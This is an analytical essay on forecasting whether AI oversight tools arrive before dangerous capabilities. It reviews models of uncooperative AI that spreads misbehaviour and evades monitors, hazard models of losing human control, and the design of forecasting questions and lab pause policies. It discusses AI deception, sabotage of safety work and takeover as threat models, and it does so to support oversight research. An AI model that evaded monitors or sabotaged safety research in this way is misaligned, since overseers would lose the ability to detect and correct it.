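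The crossing is gradual. AI labour matches human labour after about a year, with no abrupt change at that point. On the central path, the share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years later, when there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour. This scenario has no sensible date for T_S or T_C, and it is close to Carlsmith's picture of a frontier that has to stay inside a safety range.

### What changes the outcome

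Any one of four changes would keep the share below 10%: half as much leakage from AI as in the central estimate, uncooperative AI that reproduces itself 30% less effectively than cooperative AI, three times as much monitoring, or fixing known problems six times as fast. Even extremely fast fixes leave the share at about 8%, because developers can only fix problems they have observed. A fix rate below the central estimate lets uncooperative AI take over completely.

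I think the most important assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. A coding agent that cheats on a task today doesn't usually cause the next model to cheat. EleutherAI acknowledges this, but it expects misbehaviour to become more self-propagating, so it counts all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%.

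Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It gives all uncooperative AI the same ability to reproduce, but the kinds that spread best would come to dominate. That ability could also rise and fall as new ways to spread appear and developers block them. These swings add risk because a temporary advantage for uncooperative AI could cause a permanent loss of control, while a temporary disadvantage wouldn't make the world permanently safe. Adding large swings to the model cut the share of simulated futures that stayed below 10% from 35% to between 20% and 27%.

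The 35% is the share of safe futures across many random draws of seven uncertain parameters. EleutherAI drew the parameters independently, then discarded draws in which the fraction of misbehaviour that developers observe changed implausibly fast. But the parameters may not be independent, because if alignment is harder than people think, leakage could be high and evasion also easy. As a rough illustration, suppose that the seven parameters contribute equally to a bell-curve score that decides whether a future is safe. If good values tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair of parameters, the safe share would rise from 35% to about 40%. It rises because the typical future is unsafe, so spreading the scores more widely moves more of them past the threshold for safety.

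### A good path and a bad path can look the same

Developers can't see the uncooperative share directly, only the misbehaviour they catch. EleutherAI examined how well that misbehaviour predicts the outcome. Of the simulated futures in which observed misbehaviour is at or below today's level when AI labour matches human labour, 60% end well, compared with 29% of the others. If developers wait until AI labour is five times human labour, the figures are 79% and 22%.

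The signal is useful, but a good reading is rare. For these percentages to average 35%, only about a fifth of all futures can have a good reading when AI and human labour are equal. About two thirds of the futures that end well would have looked worrying at that point.

However long developers wait, a clean record also can't show that they are safe. For every good path in the simulations, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. It is easier for developers to learn that they are in trouble. By the time AI and human labour are equal, a third of all simulated paths are more than one percentage point away from every good path.

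A sudden failure would be easier to notice than a gradual one. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a new model is adversarial almost from the start. EleutherAI models this as a jump in leakage to 0.9. Observed misbehaviour then rises sharply before it falls, because the new uncooperative labour needs time to develop ways to hide. When leakage is constant and detection is poor from the start, the share can reach the same near-total takeover without this rise and fall in observed misbehaviour.

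One of the model's predictions already has some support, since newer audits find more misbehaviour in old AI models. Another prediction could still prove wrong. If developers put no more effort into finding and fixing problems, the trend in observed misbehaviour should bend upward as AI does more of the development work. EleutherAI expects evidence that AI systems are passing misbehaviour on to one another to accompany that bend. If the bend appeared without such evidence, it would probably have another cause.

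### Gan's model of the takeoff period

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one AI lab from the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which fully automates software engineering, to the arrival of AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The AI Futures Project defined both milestones. The model, by an economist at Texas A&M University, works with months and probabilities of catastrophe.

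The lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, 50% of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Capability F rises from 0 to 1, and improving models make capability research up to ten times as fast for the same compute. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard per month is

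λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The term h(F) is *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of capability F in use, which builds up over time. The term with k(F) is *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, so it grows with each increase in capability. Crossing the same capability range more slowly adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Each additional 0.69 of safety knowledge, S, halves both hazards.

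### Where the 75% and the 8% come from

In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the probability would fall to about 40%. The example also allows about a year of delay before a rival catches up. Gan took these judgments as given.

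Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan inferred it from the scenario's probabilities. Gan represented the capped regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute stands still and safety research continues at its usual share. For the pause to reduce the probability from 75% to 40%, each month of safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan calls this the fitted productivity and describes the scenario's magnitudes as judgments, not estimates.

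Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a hazard ceiling of about 1.6% per month for each of three companies and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge, S, has to reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. Putting all compute into safety research makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because returns diminish. At the fitted productivity, learning enough would take 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, which is the time development takes at full speed plus the permitted delay. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

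The policy that does well is *learn, then replay*. For 12 months the lab puts all its compute into safety research, and its models don't advance. Compute quadruples over that year, so the lab can then follow its full-speed path using only 12.5% of its compute for capability research instead of 50%. The rest goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

This policy meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it's an open question whether some other policy would work. The usual comparison with 75% slightly understates the policy's benefit, because the 75% assumes the full fitted productivity. By Gan's formulas, full speed at the lower productivity would carry a risk of about 88%. The policy gives up 13% of the value of customer services over five years, and all of that value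 over the first two years.

The ceiling alone does not guarantee a probability of catastrophe as low as 8%. A lab whose hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% probability, slightly more than in the full-speed scenario. The 8% figure is lower because hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

The policy also works only if safety lessons from early models help protect later ones. If half the knowledge is lost as capability rises, research must be more productive than the fitted value for learning first to achieve both promised results. Stronger models could, however, be better research subjects. If half the knowledge is lost but research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start a year's pause in the full-speed scenario moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at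 once, so even in this case pausing too early adds only about 3 percentage points of risk.

Many people would start from a lower number than 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of 25% for misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Using these figures instead doesn't change the productivity that either promise requires, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion.

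### Assumptions about dependence

| | What links safety and capabilities | What data constrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Whatever each forecaster has in mind | None until a question resolves |
| EleutherAI | AI labour drives automation, monitoring and evasion together; uncertain parameters are drawn independently | Audit scores, observed misbehaviour and one supported prediction |
| Gan | Safety and capability research compete for compute; safety knowledge protects later models | Past growth in compute; the main risk figures are judgments |

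EleutherAI's model includes uncooperative AI, an untrustworthy version of the helper, and monitoring gets worse as the amount of it grows. In Gan's model, safety research is equally productive however untrustworthy the current AI is. But Gan's lab can put all its compute into safety for a year, while EleutherAI fixes the division of effort in each run. Neither model's result would easily carry over to the other. For example, a year of safety work would be less useful if the AI doing the research were sabotaging it.

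All of the headline numbers would change substantially under modestly different assumptions. EleutherAI's 25% becomes 1.5% if only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads. Gan's result is just as sensitive to the AI Futures Project's guess that capping risk would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 40%. If that guess were 60%, refitting Gan's equations would give a monthly reduction in hazard of 3.6%, and no policy could then keep the same ceiling and deadline, even if the monthly reduction were known exactly. The Metaculus figure can fall from 10% to about 2% just because AGI is expected sooner.

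Some of the reasoning holds whatever happens to leakage or evasion. The observed rate of misbehaviour is the true rate multiplied by the fraction that developers catch, so an observed rate of 2.5% fits a true rate of 2.8% if they catch 90% of it, or 8.3% if they catch 30%. Tsiatis's theorem describes a similar problem, in which different explanations fit the same data, but here better audits of the same models could eventually show which explanation is right.

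In both models, extra time helps mainly because safety work gets done in it. In EleutherAI's model, slowing everything equally changes only the dates. In Gan's, a year's pause at the start, with the freed research compute moved to safety, cuts the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points at the fitted productivity. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing capability research for the whole period raises that probability by 5.4 points. A pause at the start still lowers it by about 4.7 points, because compute builds up during the pause and the lab then spends less time at the dangerous levels.

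Gan's minimum learning time also holds whatever numbers are put into the model, provided that safety knowledge reduces hazard in the way the model assumes. If a regulator can't rule out that safety research will be very unproductive, they can't promise both a strict limit on danger and a short delay.

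## How should forecasters word and score a race question?

No forecasting site could settle the question "Will adequate oversight tools arrive before deceptive capability?", though it is close to how people talk about the race. Two careful readers could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether either event had already happened. In one survey, different wordings moved experts' median dates by decades, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked.

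### Rewriting the question

The first step is to replace "adequate" and "deceptive" with tests, as the invented detector test and sabotage exercise already do.

The detector has to work on the most capable model on sale that day, and the question should specify the version of that model that customers use. Sarma and colleagues recall that Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking, and that it differed substantially from the version Meta released. A detector's makers could likewise choose an unusually easy version if the question let them.

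The question should also name an outside judge to run both tests and to repeat any test that is passed, using material nobody has seen. Outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced its own model's score. For the detector that really catches 92% of lies, repeating the test cuts the chance of a lucky pass from about 7% to about 0.5%.

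With a window of dates and some rules for awkward cases, the question might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Which event happens first between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028? |
| Oversight event | A detector that reads internal activity catches 95% of 200 planted lies with at most 1% false alarms, then repeats this on 200 new lies. It must work on the public version of the model that leads the Epoch Capabilities Index that day. The date of the first pass counts. |
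| Capability event | Any developer's model completes the hidden sabotage in half of 200 runs while the monitors miss it, then repeats this. The date when the developer finished that version counts. |
| Possible answers | Oversight first, capability first, or neither. |
| Judge | A named outside evaluator runs both tests every quarter, and can test saved models until June 30, 2029. |
| Ties | If both dates are the same, the answer is "capability first". The record marks any gap of less than 30 days. |
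| Disputes | Three people with no financial link to a developer vote within 30 days and publish their reasons. |
| Discontinued test | The evaluator keeps using the last version. If it has leaked or stopped working, the three judges choose a replacement before seeing any results on it. If they can't, they cancel the question and publish the reason. |

The extra six months allow time to detect capabilities that arrive just before the window closes. At the 60% catch rate per round assumed earlier, two more quarterly rounds will catch 84% of them.

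Near-ties should be rare in the large race. With constant hazards and independent times, the two events fall within 30 days of each other about 1% of the time. In small races that run ten times as fast, this happens about 11% of the time.

Test problems are much more likely. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Cancelling a question when its test fails can bias the record. Suppose a model good at hiding also ruins the detector's test, so the judges cancel half of the races that the capability wins. If oversight wins 40 races and loses 60, the record would show 40 wins and 30 losses, a win rate of 57% instead of 40%. Organisers should therefore keep cancelled questions in the published record, as Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*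 (2026) does for its forecasts about American democracy.

Even careful wording may not capture what people mean by adequate oversight. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests asking several overlapping questions about a vague concept and combining the answers. For the detector, forecasters could give separate answers for catching 90%, 95% and 99% of planted lies. This takes more work, and Sempere warns that very similar questions can be dull to forecast.

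### Fixed dates instead of "before"

If a question asks whether oversight will arrive before dangerous capabilities but sets no deadline, it may take decades to resolve, or never resolve if neither arrives. A yes-or-no question with a deadline can be misread. If forecasters give an 18% chance that oversight comes first by the end of 2028, readers may take the other 82% as the chance that dangerous capabilities come first, when most of it is the chance that neither will have arrived by then. Offering three answers avoids this: oversight first, dangerous capabilities first, or neither by the deadline.

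In the running example, with constant hazards and independent times, the forecast depends on the date as follows (some rows add up to 101% because of rounding).

| By the end of | Oversight first | Capability first | Neither yet | Eventual chance of oversight first, from these answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 18% | 26% | 56% | 18% to 74% |
| Year 5 | 31% | 46% | 24% | 31% to 54% |
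| Year 10 | 38% | 57% | 6% | 38% to 43% |

The eventual split is 40 to 60, but two-year answers alone are compatible with almost any split, since either side could win all the remaining races. Forecasters who care about the eventual winner should answer for several dates. Later answers are harder to trust. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. But experts did reasonably well in a later study of slow-moving political trends over 25 years.

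### What else to ask

Forecasters should also forecast each timeline separately, such as the chance that the detector passes by the end of 2028 whether or not the capability comes first. Both forecasts can resolve if the evaluator keeps running the tests after the first event occurs. If the capability event were a seizure of power instead, the organisers would have to describe a hypothetical world in which the detector's makers continue their work.

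The separate answers let anyone check the forecast. A forecaster who gives 18%, 26% and 56% must put the chance of the oversight event within two years between 18% and 44%, and the chance of the capability event between 26% and 44%. These are Peterson's bounds, applied to one person's forecast instead of a record of races.

Within those limits, a forecaster's answers imply how likely they think the detector is to arrive by the deadline if the capability arrives first. In the running example, the detector has a 21% chance of arriving within two years, about 3 points more than its chance of arriving first. Those 3 points come from the 26% of futures in which the capability arrives first, so the detector arrives by the deadline in about 12% of those futures. A forecaster who said 35% instead of 21% would be implying about 65%, and many people would want to change one of their answers after seeing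 that.

A forecaster can also say how likely one event is given the date of the other. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023), which covers how to get probabilities from experts, warns against conditions that the expert would find surprising or extreme. One way to avoid such conditions is to divide the forecaster's own capability timeline into four equally likely periods, with boundaries here at about 1.7, 4 and 8 years.

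| When the capability arrives | Chance that the detector came first |
|---|---|
| Before year 1.7 | 9% |
| Years 1.7 to 4 | 27% |
| Years 4 to 8 | 48% |
| After year 8 | 76% |

The average is 40%, as it must be to match the eventual chance of oversight coming first. Someone who expects research on both sides to be fast or slow together might answer 30%, 38%, 44% and 48%. That also averages 40%, but the flatter pattern reflects a belief about dependence that the overall figure doesn't show. If a forecaster's average doesn't match their direct answer, they should reconsider all the answers, because the order of the questions is arbitrary.

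Combining forecasts can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%, even when each person's do. Suppose three people give probabilities of 10/10/80, 20/40/40 and 40/20/40 for oversight first, capability first and neither. The medians are 20%, 20% and 40%, which add up to only 80%. The averages are 23%, 23% and 53%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. Bright Line Watch uses averages for this reason when a question has several possible outcomes.

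### Report a range

Even a coherent forecast contains an assumption about dependence, and readers should be able to see how much it matters. Keeping the two timelines fixed and changing only the copula gives:

| Dependence | Oversight first within 2 years | Capability first within 2 years | Neither within 2 years | Oversight first eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 26% | 56% | 40% |
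| Clayton copula, θ = 1 | 16% | 25% | 60% | 34% |
| Anything possible | 0% to 21% | 9% to 29% | 50% to 71% | 0% to 85% |

The ranges in the last row apply to one column at a time. The two-year ranges are much narrower than the eventual one because the probability that the detector comes first within two years can't exceed the probability that it arrives within two years. This limits how much an unknown link between oversight and capabilities can matter. A useful report would give the forecaster's own answer, the answers under a few named kinds of dependence, and the full range. A forecaster who thinks part of the range is absurd can say which link rules it out.

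### Honest forecasts and lucky ones

A *proper scoring rule* is one under which forecasters expect their best score by stating what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score. For three possible answers, it gives the outcome that happened a value of 1 and the others 0, then adds up the squared differences from the forecast. Lower is better. If neither event happens, the forecast of 18/26/56 scores

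0.18² + 0.26² + (1 − 0.56)² = 0.29.

Someone who believes this forecast expects to score 0.59 by reporting it and 0.88 by claiming certainty that neither event will happen, where lower scores are better. But claiming certainty still earns a perfect score 56% of the time, so one race is a poor test of honesty or skill.

In Sempere's starker example, a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year takes 50 years on average to arrive, and until then the people who said 0% have a better record than those who said 2%. This problem shows up in real tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions from 2022 that have now resolved. Individual forecasters, including experts and "superforecasters" with outstanding records, failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that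 extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly.

Predicting little change would have been a poor strategy for AI. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, however, so raising every forecast of progress wouldn't fix the problem.

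Organisers can score forecasts before a question resolves. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, compares their forecasts on unresolved questions with a recent human crowd forecast, on the grounds that crowds move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. That makes sense a week before the deadline, but years earlier it mostly rewards forecasters for agreeing with the crowd, even when the crowd is wrong.

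### When nobody could collect

Proper scoring also assumes that forecasters care equally about their score in every outcome. Sempere points out that anyone betting on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth has a reason to answer no, because the winnings would matter less if it did. This problem can be worse for a race question.

If the capability event is a successful seizure of power and nobody can collect a reward afterwards, a forecaster who believes 18/26/56 maximises their expected reward by reporting 24/0/76, which drops the 26% and scales up the other two figures in proportion. If there is an even chance that the forecaster could still collect after a seizure, the best forecast to report is about 21/15/64. The published chance of the worst outcome would then be 15%, although the forecaster believes it is 26%.

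Defining the capability event as passing a laboratory exercise removes most of this distortion, because people would normally still be around to pay out. Some distortion remains because a model that passes the exercise could cause a disaster before the deadline.

Organisers can also pay forecasters before anyone knows the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divided forecasters into two groups and rewarded each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. In a randomised experiment, these forecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the real outcome, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that reciprocal scoring was slightly but not significantly less accurate than ordinary scoring, and leaves open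 whether it works in other settings. The experiment had to use questions with known answers to measure accuracy, so it can't show how the method performs on questions that may never have an answer.

The incentive to agree also discourages people from using private information. Karger and colleagues reply that information spreads in large teams: if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. That argument holds for an obscure article, but not for a confidential test result known to five employees of one company. An employee who knows that the detector is failing would score better by predicting what the uninformed group will say.

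Forecasters who are good at predicting other people's forecasts also tend to give lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in the 2022 tournament, the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may understand the opposing arguments better. But if most participants gave low estimates, those who did the same would also have found it easier to guess what others thought.

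### Conditional questions

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because decision-makers can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their actions would change it. For a race, forecasters might estimate the chance that oversight comes first both if some earlier event happens and if it doesn't.

Some evidence suggests that well-chosen conditions are informative. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds on AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change the probability they gave to AI causing human extinction by 2100. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites.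 The most informative popular question, whether OpenAI's Superalignment project would succeed, was 0.28% as informative as knowing whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. The most informative interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a poor response to them, was 6.34% as informative.

The factor of nine is very uncertain because it comes from only eight forecasters. It also measures how much people *expect* to change their minds, and the first chance to see whether they do will come in 2030. The method is also expensive, so it is better suited to choosing a few important conditions than to writing hundreds of small questions. Metaculus has posted four of the most informative questions, paired with the extinction question, in a series that stays open until July 2100.

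Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as forecasts of cause and effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates during the pandemic. Governments were more likely to impose them when deaths were high, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that mandates save lives.

A pause in AI development could look harmful for the same reason. Suppose danger is equally likely to be near or far. If it is near, developers pause 80% of the time, and pausing raises the chance of oversight coming first from 20% to 30%. If it is far, they pause 20% of the time, and pausing raises that chance from 60% to 70%. The pause adds 10 points either way. But the correct forecast that oversight comes first is 38% if developers pause and 52% if they don't, because a pause is a sign that danger is near.

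Karger and colleagues have forecasters imagine that someone imposes the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. That describes the effect people want to know about, but nobody can observe the world both with and without the policy, so organisers would have to rely on something like reciprocal scoring. Ordinary conditional questions resolve only when the condition is met, so if each condition has a 10% chance, organisers need about ten questions to get one result.

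### Resolution councils

Some questions need a judge even when they are worded carefully. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, relies heavily on a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best estimate when no public source could settle a question. For a race, a council could decide whether a new detector is similar enough to the one in the question, or whether a model would have passed a test that nobody ran.

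The forecasters are then partly predicting the council. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a detector meets the standard, and expects the council to judge correctly 85% of the time whether or not it does. Their honest forecast that the council will say the detector meets the standard is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%. Organisers could estimate the size of this problem by giving two independent councils the same sample of cases and counting how often they disagree.

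Councils are most useful for judging evidence that will exist by the deadline. The same list includes a question about how much extinction risk comes from training much larger models, with a note that using a council there would somewhat defeat the purpose because its members might know no more than the forecasters. In a race question, a council can reasonably decide whether a detector passed, but asking it whether oversight is "adequate" would bring back the original problem.

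### Building a track record

Nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, because it hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues therefore propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. The small races between particular safeguards and capabilities would suit these tournaments well. In races ten times as fast as the running example, the 18/26/56 split appears after about ten weeks instead of two years, so a new round could start every quarter.

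It takes many races to separate skill from luck. Suppose one forecaster gives the true probabilities, 18/26/56, for every race, and another gives 10/15/75, which puts too much probability on no change. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by about 0.055 per race on average, but the difference in a single race has a standard deviation of about 0.29. The expected difference reaches two standard errors after about 110 independent races, or 28 per quarter for a year. Real forecasters answer questions of unequal difficulty, so organisers usually adjust the scores for that, as *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) describes.

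The main difficulty is getting independent races. If the score differences in every pair of races had a correlation of 0.01, no number of races would provide more information than 100 independent ones. Forecasters would therefore learn more by continuing for several years, with different developers, safeguards and evaluators, than by adding questions about the same few models in the same quarter.

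Writing that many questions no longer takes a large staff. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote and resolved 1,499 questions. From a random sample of 100, the researchers estimated that about 4% of the questions should be cancelled and that the system resolved about 5% of the rest wrongly. Those rates are tolerable when the outcomes are fairly evenly balanced but not when one is rare. If 100 questions each ask about an event with a 2% chance, about 2 events should occur, but a 5% error rate for both outcomes would lead the system to record about 7. The system also missed two of the three questions in the sample that a human expert would have cancelled. People should therefore check at least the rare outcomes and the disputed cases.

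The questions could also go to an existing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes one that collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders and others. Practice may also help. In an experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress on benchmarks.

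It is harder to decide how much a good record in small races should count in the large one. Sempere calls it a "Faustian bargain" to weight long-range forecasts by short-range accuracy, because habits that work over months may fail over decades. The evidence so far supports that caution. Among the 169 experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions that have resolved had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so picking the most accurate forecasters would have done little to settle which view of that risk to trust. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, which will show whether accuracy over five to eight years is a better guide.

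## What should an AI lab forecast in order to decide what to do?

Unlike an outside forecaster, an AI lab can change the hazards, for example by hiring oversight researchers or postponing a training run. To choose between such policies, it needs to know what would happen under each one. A forecast of what *will* happen isn't enough, because it already depends on a guess about what the lab will do.

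Suppose forecasters give oversight a 70% chance of coming first in the running example, because they expect developers to hold back half of the models that would otherwise become dangerous before there is a detector. Lab managers read this, conclude that oversight will probably come first, and drop their plans to hold models back. The chance then falls to 40%, although 70% was correct for the policy the forecasters expected.

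It is more useful for the lab to forecast what would happen if it paused today, regardless of the warning signs, than to forecast the chance of success given that it pauses. The second forecast can also mislead, because a pause is often a sign that danger is near.

### Splitting a policy into two parts

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a treatment affects two competing events. In an example from *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020), two scientists know how a treatment changes the rates of death and of kidney events, but they can't agree on how it causes the kidney events. A treatment could cause them by damaging the kidneys, or by keeping patients alive longer, which gives patients more time to develop kidney trouble.

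No doctor can prevent all deaths to find out what the treatment would then do to the kidneys. Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, instead imagine dividing the treatment into two components, one acting on the event of interest and the other on the competing event. A patient could then receive both, neither, or just one. The *separable direct effect* is the first component's effect on the event of interest. The *separable indirect effect* is the effect the second component has on that same event by changing the competing event. Together they make up the total effect.

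A slowdown in AI development can have the same two parts. Suppose that it halves the capability hazard but also cuts the oversight hazard by a quarter, because researchers have fewer new models to study. The chance that the detector arrives within five years, and before the dangerous capability, is then:

| | Oversight work at full pace | Oversight work slowed by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities at full pace | 31% | 24% |
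| Capabilities at half pace | 36% | 29% |

The slowdown lowers the chance that oversight comes first within five years from 31% to 29%. Slower capabilities add 5.8 percentage points, but slower oversight work subtracts 7.4. A lab that knew this would try to slow capabilities without slowing oversight work, which would raise the chance to 36%. It might do this by giving its oversight team access to other developers' models. It would also look beyond five years, because even the imperfect slowdown raises oversight's eventual chance of coming first from 40% to 50%.

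The main attraction of the method is that each cell in the table describes something a lab could conceivably do. The method assumes that the treatment can be split into separate components. Moving chips from training to oversight is easy to split, since a lab could take chips away from training without giving them to anyone else. Not starting a training run is harder to split, because it both avoids the danger the model would pose and leaves the lab's researchers without that model to study. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) extends the approach to components that affect a common cause of both events, in which case the two effects are no longer simply "direct" and "indirect". In AI, an example would be a pause that made researchers quit.

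Medical researchers can estimate these effects from a trial if they have also measured whatever influences both events. No lab has a trial of slowdowns, so a lab would have to fill in the cells with judgment and some narrower measurements.

### A pause or more oversight research

If a lab could stop all progress toward the dangerous capability for L years, the chance of oversight coming first would become

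1 − (1 − p) × e^(−hL),

where p is the chance without a pause and h is the oversight hazard during it. In the running example p is 0.40. With oversight work at its full rate of 0.116 per year, a one-year pause raises the chance to 0.47. If that work slows by half for want of new models, the pause raises it only to 0.43, and if the work stops, the pause gains nothing.

Permanently doubling the oversight hazard gives a 0.57 chance that oversight arrives before dangerous capabilities. A pause would have to last 2.9 years to match that. But doubling a research field takes time, and if the doubling takes effect only after two years, the chance is 0.50. If it takes effect immediately but the better understanding of models also speeds up capabilities by a quarter, the chance is 0.52.

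These figures for a pause assume that every developer stops. If five developers contribute equally to the capability hazard and only one pauses for a year, the chance that oversight arrives first rises only from 0.40 to 0.41. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it thought was missing (News Times, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had earlier said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026).

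That argument depends on a forecast of what competitors will do. In a simple example by Carlsmith, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence alone, 60% if a rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing can make sense if the rival is also rushing, but be a terrible idea otherwise. A lab that rushes because it assumes its rivals will may help cause them to rush.

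Some of these inputs are measurable. Outside auditors could count the chips and staff assigned to each side, and a lab could run an experiment to measure how much oversight work slows without new models. For example, it could give a random half of 20 oversight projects its newest model and keep the rest on an older one for a few months. If the standard deviation of project pace is half the average, a slowdown by half would be about 2.2 standard errors. Projects that share results would blur the comparison, but the lab would still learn more than from asking the researchers.

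The effect of money is harder to measure. A lab can see whether a bigger team improves a detector's score faster, but not how many months sooner the detector will arrive as a result, and Gan had to infer the productivity of safety research from another person's guesses. The hazards themselves will remain matters of judgment, as will how rivals would react to a pause.

### Forecasting the margin

A lab should forecast the *margin*, T_C − T_S, which is the time between the safeguards being ready and the capability arriving. It is positive if the safeguards are ready first. For the policies above, with independent times and constant hazards, the margins look like this:

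| Policy | Chance of oversight first | Median margin | Margin in the worst tenth of futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.40 | −1.6 years | −15.5 years or worse |
| One-year pause, oversight at full rate | 0.47 | −0.6 years | −14.5 years or worse |
| One-year pause, oversight at half rate | 0.43 | −1.1 years | −15.0 years or worse |
| 2.9-year pause, oversight at full rate | 0.57 | +1.3 years | −12.6 years or worse |
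| Oversight hazard doubled | 0.57 | +0.8 years | −6.3 years or worse |

The last two policies have the same race probability, so a lab that looked only at that number would think them equally good. The long pause has the better median. But in the worst tenth of futures under the pause, the detector arrives at least 12.6 years after the dangerous capability, compared with at least 6.3 years under the investment. A pause adds its own length to the margin in every future, while faster research helps most in the futures where the wait is longest. These waits are so long partly because of the assumption that hazards are constant.

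The lower tail of the forecast margin, the time between safeguards being ready and dangerous capabilities arriving, matters most because a large margin in one future doesn't make up for a negative one in another. Having safeguards ready a year early helps somewhat, but much less than six months of dangerous capabilities without safeguards can hurt.

Labs would need a separate forecast for each dangerous capability they track. Suppose a lab expects its safeguards against one kind of weapons misuse in 8 months and the matching capability in 12, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 months. If the two dates follow independent bell curves, the average margin is 4 months and the safeguards have a 79% chance of being ready first. The tenth percentile of the margin is −2.4 months. It would be −0.6 months if the dates had a correlation of 0.5, and −3.8 months if the correlation were −0.5. So a lab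 still can't ignore dependence between the dates, but it can express the effect in months.

The lab could then decide in advance not to start its next large training run while the tenth percentile is below zero. In the independent case, this means postponing the capability by 2.4 months, or by 4.8 months if safeguards work slows by half during the delay. Managers also need to allow for late detection. If quarterly tests find a capability an average of 3.5 months after it arrives, a recorded margin of +2 months is actually about −1.5 months.

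Any percentile is somewhat arbitrary, but one simple rule for choosing is to act when the probability of a bad outcome exceeds the loss from acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If a delay loses the lab 1 unit and would certainly prevent a loss of 20, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. But if the lab would bear only 4 of those 20 units, it would be better off waiting until the probability reaches 25%. This is a good reason to settle the rule before seeing the forecast, and to involve people who would bear the rest of the loss.

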